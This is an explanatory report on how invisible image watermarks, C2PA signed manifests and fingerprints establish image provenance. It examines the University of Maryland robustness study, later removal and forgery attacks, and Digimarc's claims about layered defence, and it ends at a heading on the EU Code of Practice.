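# Can invisible watermarks show where images come from? The robustness critiques and Digimarc's replies

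## What invisible watermarks, fingerprints and signed manifests do

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. Film distributors and cinemas used such marks to trace pirated copies long before AI could generate a convincing photograph. Interest in watermarks revived once AI could do so, because a company can mark every picture its image generator produces, and a newspaper or social network can then check a picture for the mark. Google marks all of its AI-generated imagery. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

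The reliability of invisible watermarks is disputed. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland showed that they could remove watermarks from images and fake them on others. Digimarc, a watermarking company, has argued that some watermarks are much stronger than others. The debate also involves signed manifests and fingerprints. A signed manifest is a record of an image's origin and edits, signed cryptographically so that changes to the record can be detected. A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from an image's content and matches against a database.

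### Writing an identifier into pixels

The simplest watermark uses the last binary digit of a colour value. An image file typically stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, illustrates the idea with two green squares whose green values are 196 and 197. They look identical, but a program can tell them apart. A program can therefore hide a pattern across the picture by using even values for 0 and odd values for 1. If the pattern repeats, a cropped piece still holds a copy of it. Rotating or resizing the image scrambles the last digits, because the editing software works out new pixel values by blending neighbouring ones.

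The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes sturdier designs in its technical report on synthetic content. One represents the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, called spatial frequencies, and slightly changes the strength of a few. People barely notice small changes to some of these frequencies, which is also why JPEG compression can discard some of them. Cropping and rotation can still break this kind of watermark.

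Many recent systems instead train one neural network to write the mark and another to read it. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe one from Adobe called TrustMark. The writing network takes a picture and a string of bits and returns a slightly altered picture. A simulator then damages that picture in ways typical of the web (18 kinds of damage in all), and the reading network tries to get the bits back. Training pushes down the sum

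L_total = α · L_quality + L_recovery

where L_quality measures how far the marked picture departs from the original, L_recovery counts the errors in the recovered bits, and α sets how much the first matters against the second. A larger α gives a fainter mark that is harder to read. Google's SynthID-Image also pairs a writing network with a reading one, and applies the mark after the picture exists, so it works with any image generator.

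The hidden message is short. TrustMark's worked example has 100 bits, 28 of which are used for error correction so that the decoder can repair up to four wrong bits. The remaining 72 are enough for about 4.7 sextillion different identifiers but too few to store the history of a photograph. In practice the message is a serial number that software uses to look up a fuller record elsewhere. Digimarc's *About Digital Watermarks* (2023), an explainer on the company's website, describes its marks as usually carrying this kind of identifier too.

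Repeating the identifier makes it harder to erase but leaves room for fewer bits. A designer can avoid that tradeoff by using a larger perturbation budget (the amount by which a watermark changes the image that carries it), but at some point people begin to see the damage.

### The detector and its threshold

The detector is the software that decides whether an image carries a given watermark and reads the identifier in it. It typically computes a score and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold that its operator chooses. Compression lowers the scores of some marked images, and some unmarked images score high by chance, so the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore detects more of the damaged watermarks but also produces more false detections in unmarked images.

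Gowal and colleagues handle this by fixing the false-alarm rate at 0.1% and measuring how many marked images the detector catches. Even that rate means about a thousand false alarms for every million unmarked images, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to end up checking most of what people share on the web. Other researchers prefer the AUROC, a single score that covers all detection thresholds. A score of 1 means the detector separates marked from unmarked images perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

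Which error is worse depends on the use. Digimarc judged false alarms more damaging in its 2010 white paper, *Identifying and Managing Digital Media*, because wrongly claiming ownership of someone's film would soon destroy confidence in the system. A similar concern applies to AI labels, where a false alarm marks a genuine photograph as machine-made.

### Ordinary edits and deliberate attacks

NIST calls a watermark robust if it stays detectable after innocuous changes such as compression, filtering or cropping, and secure if it withstands deliberate attempts to remove, tamper with or forge it.

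A social network compresses every picture in roughly the same way, whether or not it has a watermark. The designer can list such edits in advance and train the watermark against them, as Adobe did with its 18 kinds of damage. An attacker chooses the edit with the watermark in mind, and can pick one that no ordinary user would make. High scores on common edits are therefore weak evidence of how a watermark will fare against an attacker.

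Removing a watermark means altering the image so that the detector can't detect the watermark. The last-digit mark survives cropping, but, as EFF points out, anyone who knows about it can easily erase it by setting every last digit to zero, which leaves the picture looking the same. Watermarks that spread their signal through the whole image take more sophisticated attacks to remove. Having a copy of the detector helps an attacker a great deal, because they can keep editing the image until the detector no longer finds the mark. Developers can make this harder by keeping the detector private, but then everyone who wants to check a picture must go through them.

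Forgery, the opposite of removal, makes the detector find a mark in an image that was never legitimately marked. Under the last-digit scheme, someone could copy the final digits from a marked AI picture into a news photograph of the same size, and the detector would classify the photograph as AI output. NIST raises a worse case, in which an image of child abuse bears the watermark of a company whose generator had nothing to do with it. The Maryland researchers call the detector's error "evasion" when a mark is removed and "spoofing" when one is forged.

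Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive. NIST considers it an open question whether difficulty and expense would stop the attackers who matter.

A detected mark is evidence that the image went through a particular company's marking software, but that evidence is weaker if the mark is easy to forge. A missing mark proves much less, because the generator may never have added one, ordinary handling may have destroyed it, or someone may have removed it.

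### Signed manifests

A signed manifest is metadata, information stored in the image file alongside the picture, like a photograph's date and camera settings. It doesn't change the pixels. The industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both the group and the standard are called C2PA. Users see C2PA manifests labeled as Content Credentials.

A manifest contains statements, which the standard calls assertions, about who made the image, with what tool, when, and from which earlier images. Collomosse and Parsons explain that the only compulsory assertion is a cryptographic hash of the pixels, a short string computed from them that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. The maker of the manifest signs it with a private key that only the maker holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from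 a recognised authority ties that key to a named company or person. If someone later retouches the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if someone rewrites the manifest, the signature check fails.

None of this helps once the manifest is lost, which happens easily. Digimarc's *Why Digital Content Authentication Requires a Layered Approach* (2024) lists everyday ways of losing metadata: uploading a picture to a social network, sending it through a messaging app, or editing it on a phone. Platforms often strip metadata on purpose, to protect users' privacy or save storage. When Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024, every social media site routinely stripped Content Credentials. An image that has lost its manifest looks the same as one that never had one.

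Digimarc's explainer argues that cryptographic signing does nothing to make metadata harder to remove or replace. That is clearly right about removal, but the point about replacement needs a qualification. An attacker can replace a newspaper's manifest, but cannot sign the new one as the newspaper without stealing the newspaper's key or deceiving a certificate authority.

An intact manifest is strong evidence that a particular signer vouched for particular statements about exactly these pixels, but it cannot show that the statements are true. NIST gives the example of a photograph signed by a camera whose built-in AI had already altered the scene. Another problem is that cameras often work offline, so they have to store their signing keys internally, where a thief may be able to get at them.

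### Fingerprints, in two senses

Fingerprinting software computes a description from a picture's visible content and searches a database for the closest match. Because it adds nothing to the pixels or the file, there is nothing to strip out, and the method also works on pictures that went into circulation years ago, provided that somebody registers a good copy.

Adobe's version uses a neural network that Collomosse and Parsons trained to ignore resizing and changes of format or quality but detect changes in what the picture shows. Detecting those changes keeps a doctored photograph from being given the original's record. The search returns a shortlist, and a second network compares each candidate with the query image to remove false matches. Adobe runs this on many millions of pictures a day from its image generator, Firefly, so that it can restore Content Credentials that a website has stripped.

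The weak point is the database, because an image that nobody registered has no match, and the person searching cannot tell whether it once had a manifest. Matching is also inexact. Digimarc noted in the 2010 white paper that a match means "sufficiently close", and that operators may have to adjust that threshold as the database grows. Like operators of watermark detectors, they have to trade misses against false alarms. A fingerprint also cannot distinguish two copies of the same work. If a cinema puts its own watermark on each screening of a film, the watermark in a pirated recording identifies the venue, but the fingerprint is the same for every venue. A good match shows only that the picture looks like one on record, and anything else it suggests about the picture depends on whether the record is right.

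Digimarc has also used "fingerprint" to mean a cryptographic proof. In April 2024 it announced a partnership with DataTrails, a company that keeps tamper-evident records of who did what to a file and when. Digimarc (2024) described the joint product as combining watermarks with "cryptographic proofs, or fingerprints". The fingerprints in the 2010 white paper, by contrast, match pictures by how they look. NIST also uses the word for both cryptographic and visual hashes. If a photograph is saved again at slightly lower quality, a visual fingerprint should still find the original, but a search by cryptographic hash will find nothing. The DataTrails announcement is therefore not a claim that the product's fingerprints can recognize altered copies.

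### Digimarc, and the order of events

Digimarc, based in Beaverton, Oregon, developed its watermarks in the 1990s, at first to protect copyright as the internet spread. Its first large commercial success was a system that deters digital counterfeiting of banknotes. It has supplied this system to a consortium of central banks for nearly 30 years. According to Digimarc's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the banks provided 41% of that year's revenue, under a contract that runs to the end of 2029. The company had 110 full-time employees and about 720 patents and patent applications. Its other products include tamper detection for gift cards, labels that expose counterfeit goods, tools for tracing leaked documents, and provenance for digital images. When Digimarc (2026) reported its second-quarter results in August, its chief executive, Paul Carreiro, stressed retail and consumer goods.

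Marking images in the age of AI is one of Digimarc's several lines of business, but the company has an obvious stake in the outcome of the argument. In a statement to the US Senate, *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, Carreiro's predecessor Riley McCormack (2023) asked for a federal standard defining what counts as a watermark, advised against building watermarks on open-source technology, and proposed that phones, computers and televisions all carry software to embed and detect them. Each of these proposals would suit a firm with a large patent portfolio and a proprietary product. In January 2024, Digimarc (2024) offered its embedding and detection tools free to content platforms and makers of devices and chips. The offer gave up some immediate income, but wide adoption would presumably have made Digimarc's format hard to avoid.

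The Maryland researchers posted their preprint on 29 September 2023. On 11 October, Tech Brew (2023) quoted one of them, Soheil Feizi, as saying that watermarks that change an image only slightly would never become reliable. Digimarc published its explainer on 30 October, citing "some recent confusion around the technology" and a new White House executive order on AI that called for watermarking. McCormack's Senate statement followed on 21 November. Given these dates, both the explainer and the statement could have been replying to the Maryland paper, but neither names it. Both respond to the general criticism that watermarks are easy to defeat, and much of what they say objects to the habit of calling metadata a watermark.

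The EFF post came last. EFF's blog listing dates Jacob Hoffman-Andrews's "AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation" to 5 January 2024, six weeks after the Senate statement, so neither Digimarc text can be a reply to it.

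## What the Maryland study proved, and whether it covers Digimarc's watermark

The Maryland paper consists of a theorem and a series of attacks. The theorem applies to every invisible watermark, including Digimarc's, but it guarantees very little about marks of realistic strength. In the attacks, the researchers defeated the watermarks they tested, sometimes with visible damage to the picture, but they did not test Digimarc's.

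### The theorem

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, analysed an attack called diffusion purification. The attacker adds random noise to a picture and then runs an image model that cleans the noise off. The result should look like the original, but the noise has drowned out some or all of the faint watermark. Theorem 1 sets a floor under the errors that any detector makes after this treatment:

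missed marks + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ)) )

Both errors are fractions, and their sum is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for guessing, because a coin flip misses half the marked images and raises a false alarm on half the unmarked ones. ᾱ is the share of the original signal that the attacker keeps, with noise making up the rest. W is the average distance between marked and unmarked images when the two sets are paired to make that average as small as possible. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so a small W or heavy noise puts a high floor on the sum of the errors.

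Suppose the attacker keeps half the signal (ᾱ = 0.5). If W = 1, the detector's error rates add up to at least 0.62, so it is not much use. If W = 4, the minimum is only 0.05, which doesn't rule out an excellent detector.

In the proof, a detector's advantage is one minus the sum of its two error rates. If bell-curve noise of spread σ is added to two pictures a distance d apart, no detector can tell them apart with an advantage greater than erf(d / (2√2 · σ)). This limit is low when d is small compared with σ, because a given noisy picture could then have come from either original almost equally well. The limit rises more slowly as d grows, so the advantage over all the pairs cannot exceed the limit at the average distance, W. The attack shrinks pixel values by a factor of √ᾱ and adds noise of spread √(1 − ᾱ), which gives the fraction in the formula. The clean-up works only from the noisy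 picture, so it cannot restore a difference that the noise has hidden.

The theorem applies however the detector works. Its lower bound holds even for a detector that uses a secret key, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping its key or software private.

The theorem doesn't cover image quality, though. A clean-up program that turned every photograph into the same grey square would push the errors to 1, but its output would be useless to an attacker. Only experiments can show whether the attack leaves a usable picture.

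The floor is also low for some of the marks tested at moderate noise, which is another reason most of the evidence has to come from experiments. Saberi and colleagues measured the average distance between pictures and their marked copies, which is an upper limit on W. For the four marks they classed as having a low perturbation budget, it ranged from 4.2 to 7.3. At ᾱ = 0.5, the floor at those distances is between practically zero and 0.04. The true W may be smaller, which would raise the floor, and more noise also raises it. If the attacker keeps only a tenth of the signal, the floor for RivaGAN, the neural watermark with the smallest distance, rises to about 0.49, but the model then has to rebuild the picture from much less.

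### The experiments

The researchers took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and watermarked them with several published methods, mostly using 64-bit keys. Moderate diffusion purification reduced the detection score (AUROC) to below 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, for every watermark that changed the image only slightly.

The abstract calls the changes to the images minimal, but the paper reports similarity scores of only 0.72 to 0.75 for the attacked low-budget images, on a scale where 1 means identical. That may be good enough for a fake on social media, but a picture editor might well notice the changes. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure performance at the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Google's researchers use.

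Two marks with higher budgets did much better. StegaStamp, which was designed to survive printing and rephotographing, kept an AUROC of 0.97 after an attack of the same strength. TreeRing, which hides a ring pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from, kept 0.98. High-budget marks aren't necessarily visible, though Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* mistakenly describes them that way. TreeRing's measured distance is very large (118) because a generator that starts from different noise produces a different picture, which needn't look any worse.

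Against these two, the Maryland team trained a substitute model, their own classifier, to tell marked images from unmarked ones. They then made small changes to the images until the classifier mislabeled them. The same changes fooled the real detector, which the team never had to query. Training the classifier took thousands of marked images, but that many from a popular image generator can be found online.

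TreeRing's AUROC fell to 0.14. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank unmarked images above marked ones, which is possible because the attack can push images in either direction. Reducing StegaStamp's detector to guessing took changes six times as large, and the paper acknowledges that people may be able to see changes of that size.

Forgery required only access to the embedding tool. The researchers used it to watermark an image of pure noise, then blended the result into clean photographs. Every detector they tried became worse at separating marked from unmarked images. RivaGAN resisted best, though some forgeries passed its detector even at strict thresholds. RivaGAN was therefore easy to remove but comparatively hard to forge, a difference that a single "robustness" score would hide.

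### "No hope" or "not necessarily impossible"?

Soheil Feizi was blunter in the press than in the paper. *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, a *Wired* article republished by TRAILS, a University of Maryland institute, quotes him on watermarks that change an image only slightly: "There's no hope." He also told Tech Brew that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information". The paper concludes that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". Such a watermark would have to change the image enough and resist both simple classifiers and noise copied from other marked images.

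These statements don't quite contradict each other, since "no hope" referred only to low-budget marks. But the "no hope" claim doesn't follow from Theorem 1 at the distances the paper measured. It is better read as a forecast that image models will keep getting better at clean-up, which will let attackers add more noise. That forecast seems reasonable. "Zero information" is harder to defend, because it would require the two error rates to add up to 1 and it leaves out all the marked images that nobody attacks.

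Tom Goldstein, another Maryland professor and one of TreeRing's designers, made roughly this objection in the *Wired* article: "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." In Goldstein's view, watermarks reduce harm by catching low-effort fakes, even though they miss sophisticated ones.

### Attacks and defences up to 2026

Some later watermarks have held up better. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) presents one that is designed so that people without the key can't tell marked images from unmarked ones, which an attacker using a substitute classifier needs to do. In the paper's tests, none of the ten kinds of attack got detection below 99% without badly degrading the images.

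*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. No watermark withstood every attack. Diffusion purification, the attack in the Maryland theorem, was one of the weaker ones on average, while attacks that regenerate much of the picture were among the most destructive. Robustness varied enormously between watermarks. Older designs based on spatial frequencies did badly, and StegaStamp was the most robust of those that software adds to a finished picture. Some watermarks built into the image generator withstood regeneration even better.

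Attacks have also become easier. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, found that adding a second watermark often suppresses the first. StegaStamp became almost undetectable when they applied it twice, although two of the eight marks they studied never fell below 50% detection. The new message usually remains readable, so whoever marks the picture last can claim to own it.

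Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangle and Drop*, trained a network to split a picture into its visible structure and a residue, and rebuild it without the residue. One setting was competitive against seven families of watermark. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports removing watermarks with few resources by reconstructing pixels, even though detection of StegaStamp and TreeRing stayed perfect after most ordinary edits in the same study.

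Another recent attack, UnMarker, works without knowledge of the watermark by disrupting the spatial frequencies that carry it. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) tested it on 50 images. StegaStamp's decoder read every bit correctly before the attack and 58% afterward, compared with 51% on unmarked images. Iqbal then put two marks in each picture, one in the fine detail and one in the coarse. A single UnMarker attack left one mark readable. Two attacks in a row weakened both but damaged the picture more.

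### Digimarc's deadbolt

Digimarc answered the general charge that watermarks are easy to defeat by comparing them to locks. The right tools can defeat both a screen-door lock and a multi-pronged deadbolt on a steel door, it said, but the deadbolt is far more secure. It likened its own watermarks to the deadbolt.

The general point is correct, and the Maryland results support it. The same attack that left detectors almost unable to find marks that change an image only slightly hardly affected detection of StegaStamp's. Digimarc also admits that any lock can be broken, which is closer to the paper's conclusion than to Feizi's "no hope" remark.

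Whether Digimarc's own mark is a deadbolt is another matter. The company lists five characteristics that a proper watermark must have:

- covert and machine-readable
- immutable: it becomes part of the image, and nobody can change the information
- ubiquitous: it can cover the whole image
- redundant: the image can suffer serious damage without losing it
- secure: the information travels only in encrypted form

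These are design goals, and Digimarc sets no passing score for any of them. Covering the whole image protects against cropping and also helps with the theorem, because distance adds up over all the pixels. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the distance for the same change per pixel, though an attacker can undo some of this by shrinking the picture. But diffusion purification also treats the whole image. Li and colleagues describe DwtDct, an older frequency-based mark, as spread across the picture, yet it did worse than any other mark under the Maryland attack. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the message, but they can destroy it without reading it. As for immutability, a new message readily displaced an old one in the re-watermarking tests of other companies' and researchers' marks.

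Digimarc also argues that nobody should build watermarks with open-source technology, because of the risk from bad actors. The argument has some merit, since Bulychev and colleagues' attacker needs only a freely available embedding tool. But Abud and colleagues found that marks with a secret key can survive a second application of the same method under a different key, which suggests that the key matters more than the secrecy of the code. Cryptographers have long held this view, known as Kerckhoffs' principle: a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows exactly how it works, provided that the key is secret. Closed code would not have stopped the Maryland attacks, since none of them required the source code of the watermark under attack.

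### The evidence on Digimarc's own mark

Closed code did not protect Digimarc's early product, PictureMarc. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, examined version 1.51, which came with Adobe Photoshop and was then the most widely used system for marking pictures. The Cambridge researchers could remove its marks with StirMark, a program they had written that stretches, shifts and bends an image too slightly for people to notice.

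The software around the mark was even weaker. Each customer had a public ID and a two-digit password, short enough to find by trial and error. In 1997, an anonymous attacker had already published a way to switch off the password check. Anyone who got past the password could mark pictures in another customer's name or replace the ID in a picture that already had one. This is hard to reconcile with "immutable", although better software could fix the password problem without changing the watermark.

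A year later, Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, compared newer Digimarc software with a system from the University of Geneva and a commercial rival, SureSign. Digimarc did well on many ordinary edits. The figures are the percentages of marks that survived:

| Treatment | Digimarc | Geneva | SureSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring and sharpening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
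| JPEG compression | 65 | 52 | 87 |
| Resizing | 81 | 81 | 97 |
| Cropping | 100 | 81 | 94 |
| Rotation, then cropping | 95 | 74 | 37 |
| Horizontal shearing | 50 | 13 | 42 |
| Random geometric distortion | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes closest to a deliberate attack. Digimarc was the only one of the three with any surviving marks, but the test used six pictures, so 17% probably means one picture. The conditions for SureSign also differed slightly. In an earlier round of tests, from August 1998, 80% of Digimarc's marks survived the first version of StirMark's distortion and none survived a later one, which gives an idea of how fast an attacker can catch up.

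All this evidence concerns software from the 1990s. A Digimarc guide archived in 2014 describes a newer "Chroma" mark for colour images that withstands a much greater range of resizing and compression than the company's "Classic" mark. Gilbane's *digimarc releases their next generation digital watermarks* (2024) carries the company's announcement of marks that only someone with an authorised private key can detect and decode. Requiring a key should hinder attacks that use the detector repeatedly, which the Cambridge researchers warned about in 1998. It does not protect against diffusion purification, which doesn't require a detector.

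No independent test of Digimarc's image watermark seems to have been made public since 1999. The company points to the scale of its deployment and to the trust of central banks. The banks' many years as customers are some evidence in the watermark's favor, but Digimarc's explainer gives no detection rates under attack for either banknotes or photographs.

Without W for the current mark, nobody outside Digimarc can calculate the minimum error the Maryland theorem implies for it. It is also unclear how well the mark survives regeneration or a second watermark, and how easily someone with a licensed embedding tool could forge it. When Digimarc marks an existing photograph, it cannot use TreeRing's method of producing a different picture, so its mark belongs to the class that WARP found most vulnerable to regeneration, though it may be the best of that class. Finding out would require the embedding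 software and an authorised key. Digimarc has helped with such a test before, supplying the software for the Cambridge benchmark in 1999.

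## Digimarc's layered defence and how it holds up

Digimarc's second reply to its critics is that no single method is enough, so publishers should combine watermarks, signed manifests and fingerprints. A watermark that sometimes fails can still be useful if another method catches the failures. Microsoft researchers and the drafters of the EU's code on marking AI content have since come to much the same view, though they value fingerprints less.

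### How a watermark recovers a lost manifest

Digimarc's *How Digital Watermarks Strengthen C2PA Content Credentials* (2023) proposed using a watermark's serial number to look up a manifest that the file has lost, and C2PA standardised the idea the following year in version 2.1. It works like this:

1. The publisher's software chooses an identifier and embeds it in the image as a watermark.
2. The software writes a manifest, which notes that the image has a watermark and which algorithm made it. It then hashes the marked image, signs the manifest and stores a copy online. The watermark has to come before the hash because it changes the pixels.
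3. A social network strips the manifest from the file.
4. A reader's browser runs the detector on the picture and reads the identifier.
5. The browser sends the identifier to the watermark company's server, which returns the stored manifest.

C2PA keeps a list of supported watermarking algorithms and specifies the format of the request in step 5, so a browser can query any company on the list the same way. The request also works with fingerprints. Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024) gives the example of a reporter who posts a picture on X, which removes the manifest. A reader who doubts the picture can now recover the manifest.

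Digimarc helped write these rules as co-chair, with Adobe, of C2PA's watermarking task force. It also built manifest recovery into its product Digimarc Validate, which it called the first implementation of the new standard.

Each company's watermark needs its own detector, and a browser can't tell in advance which one to run. Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated a way around this that puts two watermarks in the picture, according to *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, a post by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. One watermark holds the identifier. The other, a "signpost" made with Adobe's open-source TrustMark, identifies which company's detector the browser should load. The companies tested this with both of their browser extensions.

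The signpost is somewhat at odds with Digimarc's advice against open-source watermarks, since anyone can study TrustMark's code and work out how to erase or fake the signpost. That matters less than it would for the main mark, because if the signpost disappears, the identifier may still be there and the browser can try every detector it has.

Digimarc's product with DataTrails uses the watermark in a similar way, but the watermark leads to an entry in DataTrails' distributed ledger, a shared log. In an undated brief, Digimarc calls the ledger "tamper-evident" in one paragraph and "tamper-proof" in the next. "Tamper-evident" is the safer description, because cryptographic proofs reveal changes to a record but don't prevent them.

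### One news photograph, four cases

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a flood. It signs a manifest, embeds a watermark that points to the manifest, and registers the photograph's fingerprint in a database.

**If the metadata is stripped,** the watermark reveals this and lets the reader recover the manifest. But if the social network also compressed the picture, its pixels no longer match the hash in the manifest. The reader learns that the picture derives from the newspaper's photograph, but not whether someone has since painted out a rescue boat. A fingerprint match doesn't rule out such an edit either. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint. To check for one, the reader would have to compare the picture with a stored copy of the original.

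**If the watermark is removed as well,** only the fingerprint can lead back to the manifest. A person should look at the match before relying on it, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

If someone copies the watermark from a newspaper's photograph onto another picture, such as a fake photograph of looters, the detector reads a genuine identifier and the server returns the newspaper's genuine manifest. Software that relied on the watermark alone would attribute the fake to the newspaper. The hash doesn't match the fake, but it wouldn't match a compressed copy of the real photograph either. Software can tell the two apart by the fingerprint, because a compressed copy still resembles the original and the fake doesn't.

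**Someone signs a false manifest for an AI image.** The forger generates an image of a flood with a program that adds no watermark, or removes the one it added, and signs a manifest saying that a camera took the picture. None of the layers detects the forgery. The signature is valid, and the hash matches because the forger computed it from the same pixels. No watermark contradicts the manifest, and the fingerprint search finds nothing because the picture is new. Readers can still consider whether they trust the signer, and C2PA can remove a dishonest signer from its trusted list, but someone has to discover the dishonesty first.

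### When layers multiply protection

In an invented example, an attack removes the watermark 90% of the time, and the fingerprint search misses 20% of the attacked pictures. If the two failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases. That is much better than the watermark's 90% failure rate alone, but only slightly better than the fingerprint's 20%, because a weak layer adds little to a strong one.

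Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 20% of the time will fail together 4% of the time if their failures are unrelated, and 20% of the time if the same pictures defeat both. Heavy cropping threatens both watermarks and fingerprints. Diffusion purification, the Maryland attack, should damage the watermark much more than the fingerprint, because the attacker wants the picture to look the same and a fingerprint depends on how it looks. The two layers therefore complement each other well against that attack.

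Watermark recovery and fingerprint recovery also depend on the same server, which stores the manifests, so an attacker who knocks it offline defeats both. Young and colleagues suggest that someone might do this just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign.

The share of photographs registered in the database matters more than any of this. The 20% miss rate assumed that all of them were. If only half are, the search misses the unregistered half and a fifth of the registered half, or 60% overall, and the combined failure rate rises from 18% to 54%.

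This arithmetic applies to removal, where one surviving layer is enough. But if software accepts a match from any layer, a forger needs to fool only the weakest, so adding layers can make forgery easier. The software therefore needs a rule for what to conclude when the layers disagree.

### Microsoft's conditions for high confidence

Young and colleagues worked out such a rule. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has a stake in manifests, much as Digimarc does in watermarks. The researchers considered a picture that a company generates and signs on secure servers, with all three layers in place and linked together. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might see after various attacks and errors.

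Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence. In 16 of these, the manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the picture. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture. A fingerprint match alone never justifies high confidence. Young and colleagues put it in their lowest confidence class and recommend it for forensic work, with a person reviewing the match.

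Digimarc's recovery method is therefore one of only two routes to high confidence, which is a real endorsement. But both routes require the hash to match, and compression changes the hash. If X compresses the reporter's picture as well as stripping its manifest, the recovered manifest counts as low-confidence evidence, and Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results. Under Microsoft's rule, then, the browser would probably have shown no provenance information to Jane, who is "reassured" at the end of Digimarc's example.

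That rule may be too strict for some purposes. Together, a surviving watermark, a matching fingerprint and a stored original that looks the same are decent evidence that a picture is a copy of the newspaper's, although they can't exclude a small edit.

News photographs are harder to secure because they start in a camera rather than on a secure server. Young and colleagues think high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline device signs the manifest, since whoever controls the device may be able to tamper with the signing software. They recommend secure hardware inside cameras. Under version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can also record how secure the signing device is, but nobody has settled how to show this to readers.

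The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look fake or fake ones look real. An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph by opening it in an AI editing tool and making a trivial change. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest that accurately records an edit to part of the image. A website that reads only the watermark may then label the whole photograph as AI-made. Every layer has worked correctly, so a stronger watermark wouldn't help. The researchers propose showing readers the original and the area that changed.

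In the opposite direction, the attacker strips an AI image of its manifest and watermark, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. No layer catches this version of the flood case. The checker can reject the picture only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Fritz (2026) also writes, in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, that the C2PA specification allowed signatures to remain valid even when the certificate behind them had been revoked.

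### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Under Microsoft's procedure, a checker that finds a valid attached manifest with a matching hash can stop without looking for a watermark. None of the 60 combinations includes both a valid attached manifest and a watermark that contradicts it.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced this combination in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They cite Digimarc's 2024 post as an example of the view that manifests and watermarks complement each other, and object that neither check depends on the other's result.

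Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then signed manifests that described the images as the work of a photo editor and left out the field that discloses AI generation. C2PA doesn't require that field, so they didn't need to forge a signature or break any encryption. The Content Credentials Verify website displayed one of the images as human-edited, but warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. A certificate from a recognised authority would have avoided the warning.

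Their solution is a joint check, which raises an alarm if an image has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. They tried it on seven sets of 500 images:

| Watermark | Manifest | Edit before signing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Pixel Seal | None | None |
| Pixel Seal | Discloses AI | None |
| Pixel Seal | Omits AI | None |
| Pixel Seal | Omits AI | JPEG compression |
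| Pixel Seal | Omits AI | 10% crop, then resizing |
| Pixel Seal | Omits AI | Simulated screenshot |

The check classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals. The detector needed 75% of the watermark's bits to be correct, and even the worst-affected image kept 90% of them correct.

The perfect score shows that comparing the two layers is easy and takes little computation when the watermark survives. The researchers applied only ordinary edits and knew which watermark to look for, so the score doesn't show how the check would perform under attack. If an attacker removed the watermark first, the joint check would put the image in the category the paper calls "Authenticated Content".

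Digimarc anticipated this problem in a 2023 post. It described an attacker who swaps an AI image's manifest for one without the AI label, and argued that the watermark would expose the swap because it still points to the original manifest. This is correct if the software reads the watermark even when the attached manifest looks fine. The Verify website didn't do this, and Microsoft's procedure doesn't require it.

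### "Irrefutable proof"

Digimarc said that its product with DataTrails provides "irrefutable proof of digital content authenticity and provenance", a phrase repeated in the brief. Neither evaluation supports this claim. A ledger can show that nobody has altered an entry since it was made, but it can't show that the entry was true. If the forger registered the AI-generated flood picture as a photograph, the ledger would keep that false claim unaltered. Someone could also remove or copy the watermark that connects a picture to its entry.

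Digimarc could defend the weaker claim that its system can provide good evidence of who registered a particular file and when. That evidence could help a photographer in a copyright dispute, or a newspaper that needs to disown a doctored version of its picture.

### The EU Code of Practice

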